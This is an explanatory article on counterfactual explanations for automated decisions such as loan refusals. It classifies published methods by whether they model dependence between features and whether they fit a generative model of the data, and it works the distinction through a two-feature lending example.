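# Classifying counterfactual explanation methods: whether they model feature dependence and whether they fit a model of the data

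## Counterfactual explanations and why dependence between features matters

A counterfactual explanation tells a person how their data would have had to differ for an automated classifier to make a different decision. A common example is a refused loan applicant who is told that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such statements as a way to explain automated decisions without revealing how the software works internally. Three years later, *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) listed more than fifty papers with methods for producing them.

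Those methods can give different answers for the same applicant and the same classifier. Much of the difference comes from two design choices. One is whether the method takes into account that features such as income and time in a job tend to move together. The other is whether it finds its answer by search alone or with the help of a statistical model fitted to the data.

### A refused loan

Redelmeier, Jullum and colleagues (2021), in *MCCE*, describe a bank whose classifier estimates the probability that a customer will default on a new loan from four features: age, sex, salary, and whether the customer defaulted on a loan last year. The bank lends if the estimate is below 10 per cent. It refuses a 36-year-old woman who has a salary of $68,000 and defaulted last year. Her actual record is the *factual*. A *counterfactual* is an altered copy of that record that receives the wanted decision,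 and there are usually many. For example, the bank would have lent to her if her salary had been $80,000, or if it had been $72,000 and she had not defaulted last year.

*Validity* means that the classifier approves the altered record. Methods do not always achieve it. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing them, reports validity as the share of cases in which a method reaches the desired decision.

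*Cost* is the distance between factual and counterfactual. The L0 cost counts the features that change, and the L1 cost adds up the sizes of the changes, once the features are on comparable scales. The two costs can rank counterfactuals differently. In the woman's case, a salary of $80,000 changes one feature by a lot, while the alternative changes two features but requires a third of the raise. Neither cost measures effort very well. Karimi and colleagues point out that the distance between two records is usually the same in both directions, yet spending $500 is much easier than saving it.

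*Actionability* means that the person could make the change. Age and sex are immutable here, so a counterfactual that alters them is useless as advice. The default is harder to classify, because a customer cannot undo it but, after a year without another, will no longer have defaulted "last year".

An altered record is *plausible* if its combination of values could really occur. Plausibility is easy to confuse with actionability, and Karimi and colleagues separate them with the case of a Middle Eastern PhD student whom the United States refuses a visa to attend a conference. A student with the same field and academic record but another birthplace is plausible and may well get the visa, but the change is not actionable because the applicant cannot change where he was born. Conversely, a person may take a series of feasible steps and end up with a record so unusual that the classifier has little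 basis for judging it.

*Recourse* is a set of actions by which a person can obtain the wanted decision. A counterfactual describes the record that would have got the loan, but it may leave open how the applicant could come to have that record. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) note in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* that advice on recourse holds only if the bank is still using the same classifier when the applicant comes back.

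With x for the factual, x′ for the counterfactual and f for the classifier, the general problem is short:

minimise cost(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = the wanted decision

In words, the problem is to find the smallest change that alters the decision. This basic version does not require x′ to be plausible. Methods add that and any other requirement by restricting which x′ the search may consider or by adding a penalty to the quantity it minimises.

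### What the 2017 proposal was for

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell were addressing a partly legal problem. People were debating whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gave citizens a "right to explanation" of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues argued that it contained no such legally binding right. They also doubted that anyone could explain the internal state of a modern classifier, with its millions of interacting variables, to a layperson. To avoid both difficulties, they proposed describing how the decision depends on facts about the person, without explaining the classifier's internals.

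They wanted such explanations to help people understand why a decision went against them, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a better result in future. For them, the ideal counterfactual describes the "closest possible world" in which the decision is different, a phrase from the philosophy of counterfactual statements. In their formal definition, some variables take new values while the others stay constant.

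They recognized that changing one variable might not be enough. A counterfactual can change several variables together, such as income and career, so that the result is "a realistic possible world". But their own procedure, a numerical search for a nearby record with the wanted score, did not ensure that variables changed together realistically. They conceded that their counterfactuals make "naive assumptions that variables are independent of one another".

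There were two reasons for treating features as independent. First, a counterfactual can be used to check a file for mistakes, and it is sensible to treat mistakes as independent. If a clerk typed the income wrongly, the time in job on file is still correct, and the applicant wants to know what the right income alone would have done. Second, an accurate causal account of how, say, age, body mass index and number of pregnancies affect each other is hard to build and harder to explain to the public. Both reasons seem fair for someone contesting a decision. They are much weaker for someone planning ahead, because a person's income seldom rises without other changes in their life.

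European law has since moved some way towards the proposal. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet* (Case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. It also held that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The law firm A&O Shearman summarised the judgment in *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. The court's wording does not specify whether the variation should be in one item or in several at once.

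### Two features and a correlation

A very small example shows what the independence assumption does. Suppose a lender looks only at income, x1, and time in the current job, x2. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation above average. Their correlation is 0.8: people with higher incomes have mostly been in their jobs for longer. Suppose also that the pair follows a bivariate normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. The classifier approves an application when

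2·x1 + x2 ≥ 2

and the applicant stands at (0, 0), average on both counts, with a score of 0.

Each unit of income adds 2 to the score, while each unit of time in job adds only 1. The smallest L1 change that leads to approval therefore raises only income, by 1, to reach (1, 0). Reaching approval through time in job alone would take an L1 change of 2, to (0, 2).

The counterfactual therefore raises the applicant's income by one standard deviation and changes nothing else. This combination is unusual among people who already have that income. Lancaster University's *Conditional Distributions* states that if x1 and x2 are bivariate normal, x2 is also normally distributed among people with a given x1. For features on this scale, its mean is 0.8·x1 and its variance is 1 − 0.8². At x1 = 1, the mean time in job is thus 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The applicant's time in job is still 0,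 which is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 standard deviations below the mean for her new income. Only about 9 per cent of people with that income have been in their jobs for so short a time.

Suppose the average income is £30,000 with a standard deviation of £15,000, and the average time in a job is six years with a standard deviation of four. Then the point (1, 0) represents someone who earns £45,000 after six years in the job, whereas the typical person earning £45,000 has been in the job for a little over nine years.

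Which approved record would be the least surprising? To answer this one needs a distance that takes correlation into account, and the standard choice is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far apart two points are relative to the spread of the data in that direction, so that a step along the line on which people usually vary counts for little and a step across it counts for a lot. Nguyen Thanh, Giang Thi Thu and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, who study credit approval, write its square as (x′ − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − x), where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix of variances and covariances. For the two-feature lender, the squared distance from the mean is

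D² = (x1² − 1.6·x1·x2 + x2²) / 0.36

In a normal distribution, the most probable points (those of highest density) have the smallest D². Density falls away from the mean, and the mean is on the refused side, so the most probable approved point lies on the approval boundary. Substituting the boundary equation, x2 = 2 − 2·x1, into the formula for D² gives (8.2·x1² − 11.2·x1 + 4)/0.36, which is smallest at x1 = 11.2/16.4, or about 0.68. The corresponding x2 is about 0.63.

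| Approved point | How one arrives at it | L1 cost | Squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | smallest L1 change | 1.00 | 2.78 |
| (0, 2) | time in job alone | 2.00 | 11.11 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | shortest straight line | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| (0.68, 0.63) | highest density | 1.32 | 0.49 |

The most probable approved point requires about a third more change than (1, 0), measured by L1 distance, and the density of applicants is roughly three times as high there as at (1, 0). In the invented units, it represents an income of about £40,200 and eight and a half years in the job.

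Choosing the counterfactual by straight-line distance gives the point (0.8, 0.4), which changes both features, but it would give the same point if the correlation were zero or negative. Changing several features at once is therefore not evidence that a method accounts for their dependence.

A squared distance of 2.78 makes the record unusual but not absurd, since about a quarter of all applicants lie farther from the mean than (1, 0) does. The distance grows quickly with the correlation. At a correlation of 0.95, the same point has a squared distance of 10.3, and only about 0.6 per cent of applicants lie farther out. Some combinations of ordinary values cannot occur at all. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2025) gives the example of a man who is pregnant.

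For the same reason, checking features one at a time does not help much. Bobek and colleagues find that very few methods give priority to plausibility, and that those that do often rely on simple limits for each feature. Such limits would accept (1, 0), because the income is well within the normal range and the time in job is exactly average. Five years earlier, *DACE* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2020) had attributed unrealistic advice to the neglect of correlations and outliers, and included the Mahalanobis distance in the cost function.

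Still, (0.68, 0.63) is not always the better advice. If an applicant gets the whole raise tomorrow, she will be at (1, 0) and the classifier will approve her. To reach the more typical record, she would have to spend another two and a half years in the job, which she may find much harder than the L1 cost suggests. The correlation describes which records are common, but it doesn't show whether a raise would cause anyone to stay longer.

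### The data manifold and generative models

If we plotted the lender's past applicants by income and time in job, they would form a long, narrow cloud along the diagonal. The corners where income is high and time in job is short, or the reverse, would be nearly empty. The *data manifold* is the region of feature combinations that real data occupy, and a counterfactual inside it is *on-manifold*. "Manifold" has a stricter meaning in geometry, where it refers to a smooth curve or surface. Researchers often assume that data with very many features lie close to a surface of this kind with far fewer dimensions. The looser sense is usually enough for a table of incomes and ages.

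The manifold rarely has a sharp edge. A bell curve, for example, never reaches zero, so someone has to decide where the manifold stops. Redelmeier and colleagues count a counterfactual as on-manifold if its changeable features, given the immutable ones, have a probability density above a small threshold ε. Whether (1, 0) is on the manifold therefore depends on the choice of ε.

Verma and colleagues draw two paths that a refused applicant could take across the approval boundary, a short one that leaves the data manifold and a somewhat longer one that stays within it. They prefer the longer path because a counterfactual unlike the classifier's training data is hard to trust. The clearest evidence for this concern comes from image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can flip a picture's label, apparently because the altered picture lies slightly outside the space of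 real images. Wachter and colleagues concluded from this in 2017 that a counterfactual should come from a possible world, and that this matters at least as much as closeness to the original input.

A method must infer the manifold from the records it has. One way to do so is to fit a *generative model*, which can produce new, realistic-looking records. Unlike the classifier, which takes a record and returns a decision, a generative model describes which records tend to occur.

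A very simple model is enough for the two-feature lender. We estimate the means, variances and correlation from past applicants and draw an income at random from a normal distribution. We then draw a time in job from the normal distribution for that income, which has mean 0.8·x1 and standard deviation 0.6. Repeating this a thousand times gives a thousand invented applicants, of whom the classifier would approve about 240. Each approved applicant is a candidate counterfactual, and the last step is to pick one close to the factual.

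Drawing the time in job *given* the income captures the dependence between them. A generative model that drew the two separately would still be a fitted model of the data, and each column of its output would look right, but the invented applicants would form a round cloud instead of a narrow one. Six in ten would lie farther from the average than (1, 0), so (1, 0) would look like an ordinary applicant.

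## How to place a method on the two axes

Both distinctions come from papers published in 2021. One paper introduced a software library and classified the library's methods by how they treat dependence between features. The other proposed a new method, classified competing methods by whether they fit a model of the data, and stated that the two classifications agree. They agree almost completely for the methods in that library, but differ for several methods outside it. The second distinction is also hard to apply because papers use the word "model" for at least three different things.

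### Three treatments of dependence

Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) presented *CARLA*, a Python library that runs eleven counterfactual methods on the same data sets and classifiers. They divide the field into independence-based, dependence-based and causality-based methods.

In an independence-based method, a change in income affects the classifier's score through income alone. These methods may search by using a solver to try combinations of changes, following the slope of the classifier's score, or sampling at random. Pawelczyk and colleagues object that such methods underestimate how difficult a change is for the person. Their example uses the same two features as the two-feature lender and makes the causal claim that income depends on tenure, so if income changes, tenure changes too.

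Causality-based methods rely on explicit causal assumptions. They start from a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, or from equations that also state how strong each effect is. A raise will lengthen the applicant's time in job if the arrow runs from income to time in job, but not if it runs the other way. A correlation of 0.8 is compatible with both graphs, so the direction of the arrow has to come from outside the data. With the true equations, a method can find the recourse that requires the least effort. Pawelczyk and colleagues consider this guarantee meaningless in practice, because the assumed equations are likely to be wrong, and they left these methods out of their benchmark.

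Dependence-based methods use the statistical relations between features without specifying which features cause which. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe this class as building its suggestions on generative models, which partly merges the two distinctions. They name two exceptions. FACE searches for a path through existing records, and DACE uses integer programming and penalizes unusual combinations of values.

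### Searching over records and searching over codes

Pawelczyk and colleagues write down one optimisation problem for independent features and another for correlated ones. The problem for independent features, which they label (I), is

minimise cost(x, x + δ) over the admissible changes δ, subject to f(x + δ) > θ

where f(x) is now the classifier's score and θ is the score needed for approval. The admissible changes exclude, for example, any change in age. This is the smallest-change problem from the previous section, with the counterfactual x′ written as x + δ.

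Formula (I) does not itself require the features to be statistically independent, although it was introduced with that assumption. The assumption enters through the choice of cost. An L1 cost adds up the changes feature by feature and ignores how the features vary together. If the cost includes a Mahalanobis distance, as in DACE, the same search over x + δ accounts for correlation.

The problem for correlated features, (D), needs a generative model g that turns a list of numbers z, called a *latent code*, into a record, so that x = g(z). The search changes the code instead of the record:

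minimise cost(x, x′) over the admissible changes δ_z, subject to x′ = g(z + δ_z) and f(x′) > θ

In practice g is usually one of the two neural networks in a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which are trained together. The encoder compresses each record into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the record from the code. Training also pushes the codes towards a simple bell-shaped distribution, so that the decoder can turn a new code drawn from that distribution into a realistic new record.

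The two-feature lender has a very simple g. Let z1 and z2 be independent standard normal numbers, and let

g(z1, z2) = (z1, 0.8·z1 + 0.6·z2)

This reproduces the lender's applicants, including the correlation of 0.8 between income and time in job. The refused applicant at (0, 0) has the code (0, 0). Raising z1 by 1 moves her to (1, 0.8), so one step in the code raises both income and time in job.

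(D) does not always give a plausible answer. Every record has a code here, and the code (1, −1.33) produces the record (1, 0), the implausible counterfactual that (I) found. The cost still compares records, so if all codes are admissible, the solution of (D) with the lowest L1 cost is (1, 0) again.

Restricting the codes can make the counterfactual more plausible. Suppose the code has only one number, so that g can produce only records on the diagonal (t, t), the direction in which the applicants vary most. The classifier approves when 3t ≥ 2, and the counterfactual is (0.67, 0.67), almost exactly the most probable approved point. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe restrictions of this kind, namely a latent space with fewer dimensions than the data and a set of admissible changes within it. How much (D) improves plausibility depends on how tight those restrictions are.

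They say that their methods "roughly fit" one problem or the other, and the fit is indeed rough. Of the five dependence-based entries in their overview table, only REVISE and CLUE search with a decoder, as in (D). Two others are variants of FACE. The fifth, CEM-VAE, changes the record directly, as in (I), and uses an autoencoder only to penalise odd-looking results.

### The claim that the two splits coincide

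Redelmeier and colleagues introduced the second axis in the first version of MCCE, from 2021. They contrasted algorithmic methods, which solve an optimisation problem, with model-based methods, which model the data distribution. When they compared MCCE with the methods in CARLA, they wrote that there was "a one-to-one relationship" between independence-based and algorithmic methods, and likewise between dependence-based and model-based ones.

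Redelmeier and colleagues listed eleven methods. The five independence-based ones fit no model of the data, and five of the six dependence-based ones use a variational autoencoder. The exception is FACE, which they called "heuristic" in their introduction and model-based later. The claim is therefore a fair description of the methods CARLA happened to contain, with one mistake, but it isn't a good general rule. Their own baseline is another counterexample. It skips MCCE's modelling step and chooses among the actual training records, so it fits no model, yet they put it with the model-based methods in their results.

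A method is easier to place if we ask the two questions separately. To test for dependence, we can imagine shuffling each column of the training data separately while leaving the classifier unchanged. Incomes and times in job then keep their own distributions but are no longer related to each other. An independence-based method will give the same counterfactual as before, while a dependence-based method will generally give a different one. For the two-feature lender, the smallest L1 change stays at (1, 0), but the most probable approved point moves from (0.68, 0.63) to (0.8, 0.4).

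For the other axis, the question is whether the method fits something that can draw new records or say how probable a given record is. The methods then fall into this grid:

| | No fitted model of the data (algorithmic) | Fitted model of the data (model-based) |
|---|---|---|
| **Independence-based** | the 2017 search of Wachter and colleagues, AR, CEM, DiCE, Growing Spheres | no clear published case |
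| **Dependence-based** | FACE (the two versions in CARLA), DACE, the MCCE baseline | REVISE, CLUE, C-CHVAE, CEM-VAE, PPCEF, MCCE |

The two versions of FACE in CARLA belong at the bottom left because they depend on how features occur together but don't fit a distribution. Both search a graph of existing records and return one of them, so shuffling the values within each column would change the result by changing which records exist.

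DACE is harder to place because it needs the covariance matrix of the features, estimated from the data. Combined with the means and an assumed normal distribution, that matrix gives a generative model, as the lender's example showed. However, DACE uses the matrix only to measure distance, not to draw records or assign probabilities. DANCE, the method of Bobek and colleagues, is hard to place for a similar reason. It represents dependence as linear or nonlinear constraints between features and looks for counterfactuals that satisfy them. Domain experts can write the constraints, in which case nothing is fitted, or DANCE can learn them from the data. Even the learned constraints describe how features relate, not how common each combination is, so DANCE seems to fit better in the left-hand column.

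CEM appears twice, as basic CEM and as CEM-VAE. The basic form searches for a small change to the record that alters the decision. Adding the autoencoder penalty turns it into CEM-VAE and moves it down a row and across a column. *Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2022) describes the penalty as a stand-in for keeping examples within the distribution, because computing the density is intractable. A single optional term can therefore change a method's class, so readers can't tell from the name "CEM" in a results table which class the numbers belong to.

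A method can use optimisation and still be model-based, so "optimisation or model" is a poor summary of the second axis. *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (2024) describes PPCEF, which uses optimisation to change a record step by step until the classifier gives the wanted decision and the record's density exceeds a threshold. PPCEF is model-based because the density comes from a *normalizing flow*, a fitted generative model that can also compute how probable a record is. REVISE is also model-based, since it uses optimisation as CEM does but searches among a generative model's codes.

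### Is the fourth cell empty?

A method could fit a model of the data without modelling feature dependence. For example, it could use the generative model from the previous section that draws income and time in job separately, keep the draws that the classifier approves, and return the nearest one. The classifier would approve about 186 out of a thousand draws, compared with about 240 if the draws preserved the correlation. The nearest approved draw would usually be close to (1, 0).

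No published method seems to work quite like this, and an apparent example in CARLA is probably a mistake. CARLA's overview table lists DiCE, which searches for several different counterfactuals at once, as independence-based and puts "Generative model" next to it, but the accompanying description mentions only gradient descent, with terms for closeness and diversity.

The closest existing method to the empty cell is CLEAR, which White and Garcez (2019) designed to explain single predictions in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*. It generates 50,000 artificial records by default, sampling categorical values in proportion to their frequency in the training data and numeric values evenly across a range. It samples each feature independently, as the empty cell requires. But CLEAR uses these records to fit a regression that approximates the classifier near the person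 in question. A separate step finds the counterfactuals by changing one feature at a time in regular steps, holding the others constant, until the decision changes.

The same is true of AR-LIME, one of the methods in CARLA. AR uses integer programming to find changes that require little effort, but it works on linear classifiers, so LIME first approximates a nonlinear classifier with a linear one. LIME replaces some of a person's values with random draws from parametric distributions (*Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, 2021) and records the classifier's outputs. AR-LIME uses these artificial people to approximate the classifier and doesn't check counterfactuals against them.

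*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is another near miss. It proposes drawing a few candidates from a normal distribution centred on the applicant's record, moving to the best one, and drawing again from there until the classifier gives the wanted decision. The covariances encode the relations between features, and a user can set each one by hand. If the user estimated the variances from data and set every covariance to zero, the distribution would be fitted but would not model dependence. That would defeat the purpose of the proposal, though, and the distribution would still describe likely changes to one applicant's record rather than the population of applicants.

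Wachter and colleagues noted that the L1 distance in their original method corresponds to treating errors in a person's file as independent draws from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. Its density falls off as e to the power of minus the distance, so the smallest L1 change is also the most probable set of errors. This distribution models the possible errors in one file, not how common different records are.

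Counterfactual methods for *naive Bayes* classifiers come close to combining a fitted model of the data with no modelling of feature dependence. A naive Bayes classifier estimates a separate distribution for every feature within each class and multiplies the results, which *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) describes as a strong assumption of conditional independence. *Viewing the process of generating counterfactuals as a source of knowledge* (Lemaire, Guyomard and colleagues, 2023) studies counterfactuals for these classifiers by simulating changes in the features and observing the effect on the prediction. However, the fitted model here is the classifier being explained, and the search uses it to get predictions, as it would any other classifier.

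The lack of examples isn't very surprising, because the main reason to fit a model of several features together is to learn how they depend on each other. A model that ignores this dependence mostly supplies typical values for each feature, and a simple upper and lower limit gives much of the same information with less effort.

### Three things called a model

The naive Bayes case is confusing because the classifier is also a model of the data. Usually the two are separate. In *CEL*, the benchmark library of Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), a user must supply both a trained classifier and a trained generative model to run PPCEF. Only the generative model makes PPCEF model-based. But the "Model Type" column in CARLA's overview table refers to the classifier, and Pawelczyk and colleagues also call the counterfactual methods "explanation models".

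A benchmark may use a separate model to evaluate counterfactuals. *CEL* fits a normalizing flow to the data and uses it to score how plausible the counterfactuals are, including those from methods that don't use the flow. This doesn't change a method's class, which depends only on what the method uses to generate counterfactuals.

Some methods don't separate the classifier from the data model. In *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (2026), the classifier itself encodes the dependencies between features in a directed graph, and the search for counterfactuals uses them. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) mentions earlier work that trains the classifier and the counterfactual generator at the same time. A method like this can't be applied to a bank's existing classifier without changing that classifier, which may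 matter more to the bank than the method's place in the grid.

In its remaining sense, "model" means a network trained to output counterfactuals directly. *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues, 2021) trains such a network to produce a batch of counterfactuals in a single pass, without a separate search for each applicant. A few months later, *Model-Based Counterfactual Synthesizer for Interpretation* (Yang, Alva and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to classify methods. It calls a method "algorithm-based" if it solves a new optimisation problem for each person, and "model-based" if it learns a distribution of counterfactuals once and then draws from it.

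Yang and colleagues' classification predates MCCE and uses almost the same terms as Redelmeier and colleagues', but it divides the methods differently. C-CHVAE, for example, fits a variational autoencoder and then tries out changes to each applicant's latent code. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, it is algorithm-based because it runs a new search for each applicant, while under Redelmeier and colleagues' definition, it is model-based because it has an autoencoder.

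A method can also prepare everything in advance without a model of the data. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) covers classifiers made of many decision trees, which divide the space of possible records into boxes with a constant decision in each. The method computes and indexes the boxes once. For each new applicant, it looks up the nearest box with the wanted decision and finds the closest point in it. All the preparation concerns the classifier. Unless a user excludes implausible boxes beforehand, the method does not account for where real people's records lie.

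Yang and colleagues' network for generating counterfactuals has to learn what real records look like, because it is trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish its output from real data. Other terms in the training objective reward the right decision and closeness to the factual. With only those terms, the generator would still learn to produce nearby approved records, but training would not reward it for making them realistic.

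CounterFlowNet, which Furman, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlowNet*, call a generative approach, makes this into a setting. It changes one feature after another, and training teaches it to produce each possible counterfactual with a probability proportional to a reward. The reward is a product:

R = (validity)^λv · (closeness)^λd · (plausibility)^λp · (sparsity)^λs

Each exponent is a weight between 0 and 1, and a weight of 0 removes the effect of its factor. Furman and colleagues ran some of their experiments with the plausibility weight λp set to 0.

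In the two-feature lender example, set λp to 0 and the other weights to 1. The points (1, 0) and (0.68, 0.63) have the same validity because both lie on the approval boundary. Closeness is e^(−distance), and the L1 distances are 1 and 1.32, so closeness is e^0.32 times as large for (1, 0). Sparsity divides the reward by e for each changed feature after the first, which gives (1, 0) another factor of e. A fully trained network would therefore produce (1, 0) about 3.7 times as often as (0.68, 0.63), even though applicants are about three times as dense around (0.68, 0.63). The result would be the same if income and time in job were negatively correlated, because their correlation doesn't enter the calculation.

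### How the terms changed

In the 2024 version of MCCE, Redelmeier and colleagues dropped the split between algorithmic and model-based methods. They instead compare MCCE with other "on-manifold" methods and adopt a survey's grouping by search strategy, under which MCCE is instance-based because it picks the most suitable example from a set of records. Those records are simulated from a generative model fitted to the data, so MCCE is still model-based by the 2021 definition.

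The new grouping splits up the old model-based class. REVISE, CLUE, C-CHVAE, CRUDS and CEM-VAE are now exceptions among the optimisation-based methods because they use autoencoders to stay near the data. FACE and MCCE are now grouped as instance-based. That seems an improvement for FACE, whose versions in CARLA fit no model of the data, but it separates MCCE from the other methods that fit one.

Kjersti Aas, who developed MCCE with Redelmeier and colleagues, still used the newer terms in a talk in Amsterdam in February 2026, contrasting optimisation-based methods, which can suggest that someone become a 17-year-old widowed professor, with on-manifold ones. These categories can overlap, because the first describes how a method searches and the second describes its results. REVISE, for example, optimises and is supposed to stay on the manifold. "On-manifold" is best read as a claim about where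 a method's answers fall, which has to be tested, while the two axes describe how the method is built.

### Questions for classifying a method

The following questions work for most methods, provided one takes them in order.

1. **Which part is the classifier?** Set it aside, along with anything that merely imitates it, such as LIME's linear approximation. If the classifier is also a model of the data, ask whether the search uses it for anything beyond the decision.
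2. **Which optional parts are switched on?** Classify the version that someone actually ran.
3. **Does the method assume what causes what?** If so, it is causality-based. A graph alone doesn't settle this. The authors of the Gaussian network classifiers speak of causality but say that their graph encodes dependencies between features and does not describe the effects of interventions.
4. **Would the answer change if someone shuffled each column of the data separately and kept the classifier fixed?** If it would, the method is dependence-based. Otherwise it is independence-based.
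5. **Does the method fit something that can draw new records or assign them a probability, and does it use this to find the counterfactual?** If so, it is model-based. For a network that outputs counterfactuals, look at what its training rewards.

C-CHVAE, on which the two 2021 papers disagreed, is easy to place. The classifier is separate, the autoencoder is essential to the method, and the method makes no causal assumptions. Trained on shuffled data, the autoencoder would learn a round cloud of applicants instead of a narrow one, so the same step in the code would lead to a different record. The autoencoder can also generate new records, and the method searches through its codes. C-CHVAE is therefore dependence-based and model-based. Whether it searches anew for each applicant concerns its speed and does not change this classification.

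CounterFlowNet also has a separate classifier and no causal graph, but its placement depends on λp. When λp is 0, shuffling the columns doesn't change the reward, so the method is independence-based. When λp is above 0, the reward includes the *local outlier factor*, which compares how crowded a record's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. This score depends on whole combinations of values, so the method is dependence-based.

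The point (1, 0) might not be a strong outlier. An ordinary record has a local outlier factor of about 1, and with all weights at 1, (1, 0) would need a factor of about 2.3 to lose its advantage over (0.68, 0.63). In a large sample of the lender's applicants, its factor would probably stay near 1, because records around (1, 0) are sparse but not isolated.

On the last question, CounterFlowNet is on the algorithmic side at either setting because it doesn't estimate how the data are distributed. It trains a network and draws samples from it, but the reward determines how those samples are distributed. The outlier score is computed from distances between training records.

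## How the surveys sort the same methods

Surveys sort counterfactual methods by what the methods need to run, which desirable properties they have, how they search, or what theory they are based on. They rarely sort them by whether they model feature dependence or whether they fit a model of the data. Each survey therefore groups a given method with different ones. A reader who knows that a method is "optimisation-based" or "probabilistic" may still not know how it treats feature dependence.

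### What a method needs in order to run

Karimi and colleagues' main table lists methods by date, from March 2014 to November 2020. For each method, it records which kinds of classifier the method can explain, which constraints it can respect, which types of data it handles, what solver it uses and how much access to the classifier it needs. They intend the table to help practitioners find methods that meet their requirements, and warn against reading it as a ranking.

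A method can have one of four levels of access to the classifier. With query access, it receives only the decision for each record it submits. With access to class probabilities, it also receives the probability the classifier assigns to each class. Gradient access shows how the score responds to a small change in each feature, and white-box access reveals all of the classifier's parameters. Growing Spheres, which samples records around the applicant in every direction, needs only queries. The method of Wachter and colleagues needs gradients. DACE needs white-box access because it gives a solver the classifier's equations.

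Access matters most when an outside firm produces the explanations. Karimi and colleagues doubt that an organisation would share its training data or its classifier's parameters, or even allow unlimited queries. But their access column doesn't reliably show which methods need data. It lists FACE under query access and REVISE under gradient access, although a firm couldn't run either method without customer records.

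The survey's most basic distinction is between describing an approved profile (a *contrastive explanation*) and naming the actions that would lead to one (a *consequential recommendation*). An explanation requires knowing only how the classifier responds to its inputs, while a recommendation also requires knowing how the inputs affect each other. Karimi and colleagues think recommendations should come first, but find that the vast majority of methods give only explanations, which need fewer assumptions. Independence-based and dependence-based methods both give contrastive explanations, since neither class assumes knowledge of what causes what.

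### Three kinds of plausibility constraint

The plausibility columns in the same table correspond more closely to the first axis. Karimi and colleagues found that methods define plausibility in three ways, and the two-feature lender example shows how much these definitions differ.

*Domain consistency* requires each value to lie within its feature's allowed range. It rules out a negative time in job but permits the point (0, 2), someone with an average income after fourteen years in the job. Only about 0.4 per cent of the lender's applicants lie farther from the average than this point.

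*Density consistency* requires the counterfactual to lie where records are likely. It favours (0.68, 0.63), the most probable approved point, over (1, 0). The survey's examples include CEM, REVISE and C-CHVAE.

*Prototype consistency* takes two forms. In one, the counterfactual must be an actual record, as in FACE. If the lender once approved someone who earned £42,000 after nine years in the job, the method can return that person's record. In the other, the counterfactual only has to be close to a typical example, which can be further from the factual than approval requires. The average approved applicant of the two-feature lender is at about (1.26, 1.17), or an income of £48,900 and almost eleven years in the job. The L1 distance from the refused applicant to this average is 2.43, compared with 1.32 to the most probable approved point. A method that uses such a prototype therefore has to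 balance closeness to the prototype against closeness to the factual.

An independence-based method can satisfy domain consistency, because the check is applied to one feature at a time. Density and prototype constraints apply to whole records, so they normally make a method dependence-based. The two constraints can also differ on the second axis, whether a method fits a model of the data, because estimating a density usually requires a fitted model while returning an existing record does not.

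### A checklist of properties

Verma and colleagues use a rubric rather than a set of classes. They list the properties that a good counterfactual method should have and record which ones each paper's method addresses. Besides access to the model, the columns cover sparsity (changing few features), closeness to the data manifold, causal relations, immutable features, and whether the method can return several counterfactuals. Another column covers *amortised inference*, where the method trains once and then produces counterfactuals for new people without a new optimisation.

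This format suits a reader with a list of requirements. Suppose a bank can offer only black-box access and wants several counterfactuals per applicant, all close to the data and with immutable features unchanged. Only one of the 29 methods in the table meets all four requirements. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters a population of candidates and keeps the best. The table also shows where the field had done little by 2020. Eleven methods have a "yes" for the data manifold, three for causal relations and one for amortised inference.

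A "yes" for the data manifold means that a method has some mechanism for staying near the data, whether or not it works. Some methods train a variational autoencoder, some limit the distance to the nearest training records, and FACE returns an existing record. The column is therefore a fair guide to the first axis but gives no information about the second.

### Search strategy and theoretical origin

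In 2024, Redelmeier and colleagues adopted a grouping that sorts methods by how they search. An *optimisation* method combines the desired properties into one quantity and minimises it with a standard algorithm. A *heuristic search* method improves a candidate step by step using local choices, which is usually faster but may miss the best answer. An *instance-based* method picks a counterfactual from a set of records. A *decision-tree* method approximates the classifier with a tree and looks for branches that lead to the desired decision.

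These classes help in judging a method's speed and how close its answers come to the best possible one, but they are a poor guide to plausibility. Wachter and colleagues' method, DACE and REVISE all belong to the optimisation class, yet they fall in three different cells of the two-axis grid. Wachter and colleagues' method ignores dependence, DACE measures it with a covariance matrix, and REVISE learns it with an autoencoder.

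The same scheme also labels methods *endogenous* if they use only feature values found in the data, and treats them as the only ones that guarantee plausibility. The guarantee holds for methods that return a whole record, but some endogenous methods combine values from different people. The lender's files contain incomes of £45,000 and job tenures of six years, so such a method could combine the two and arrive at (1, 0) again.

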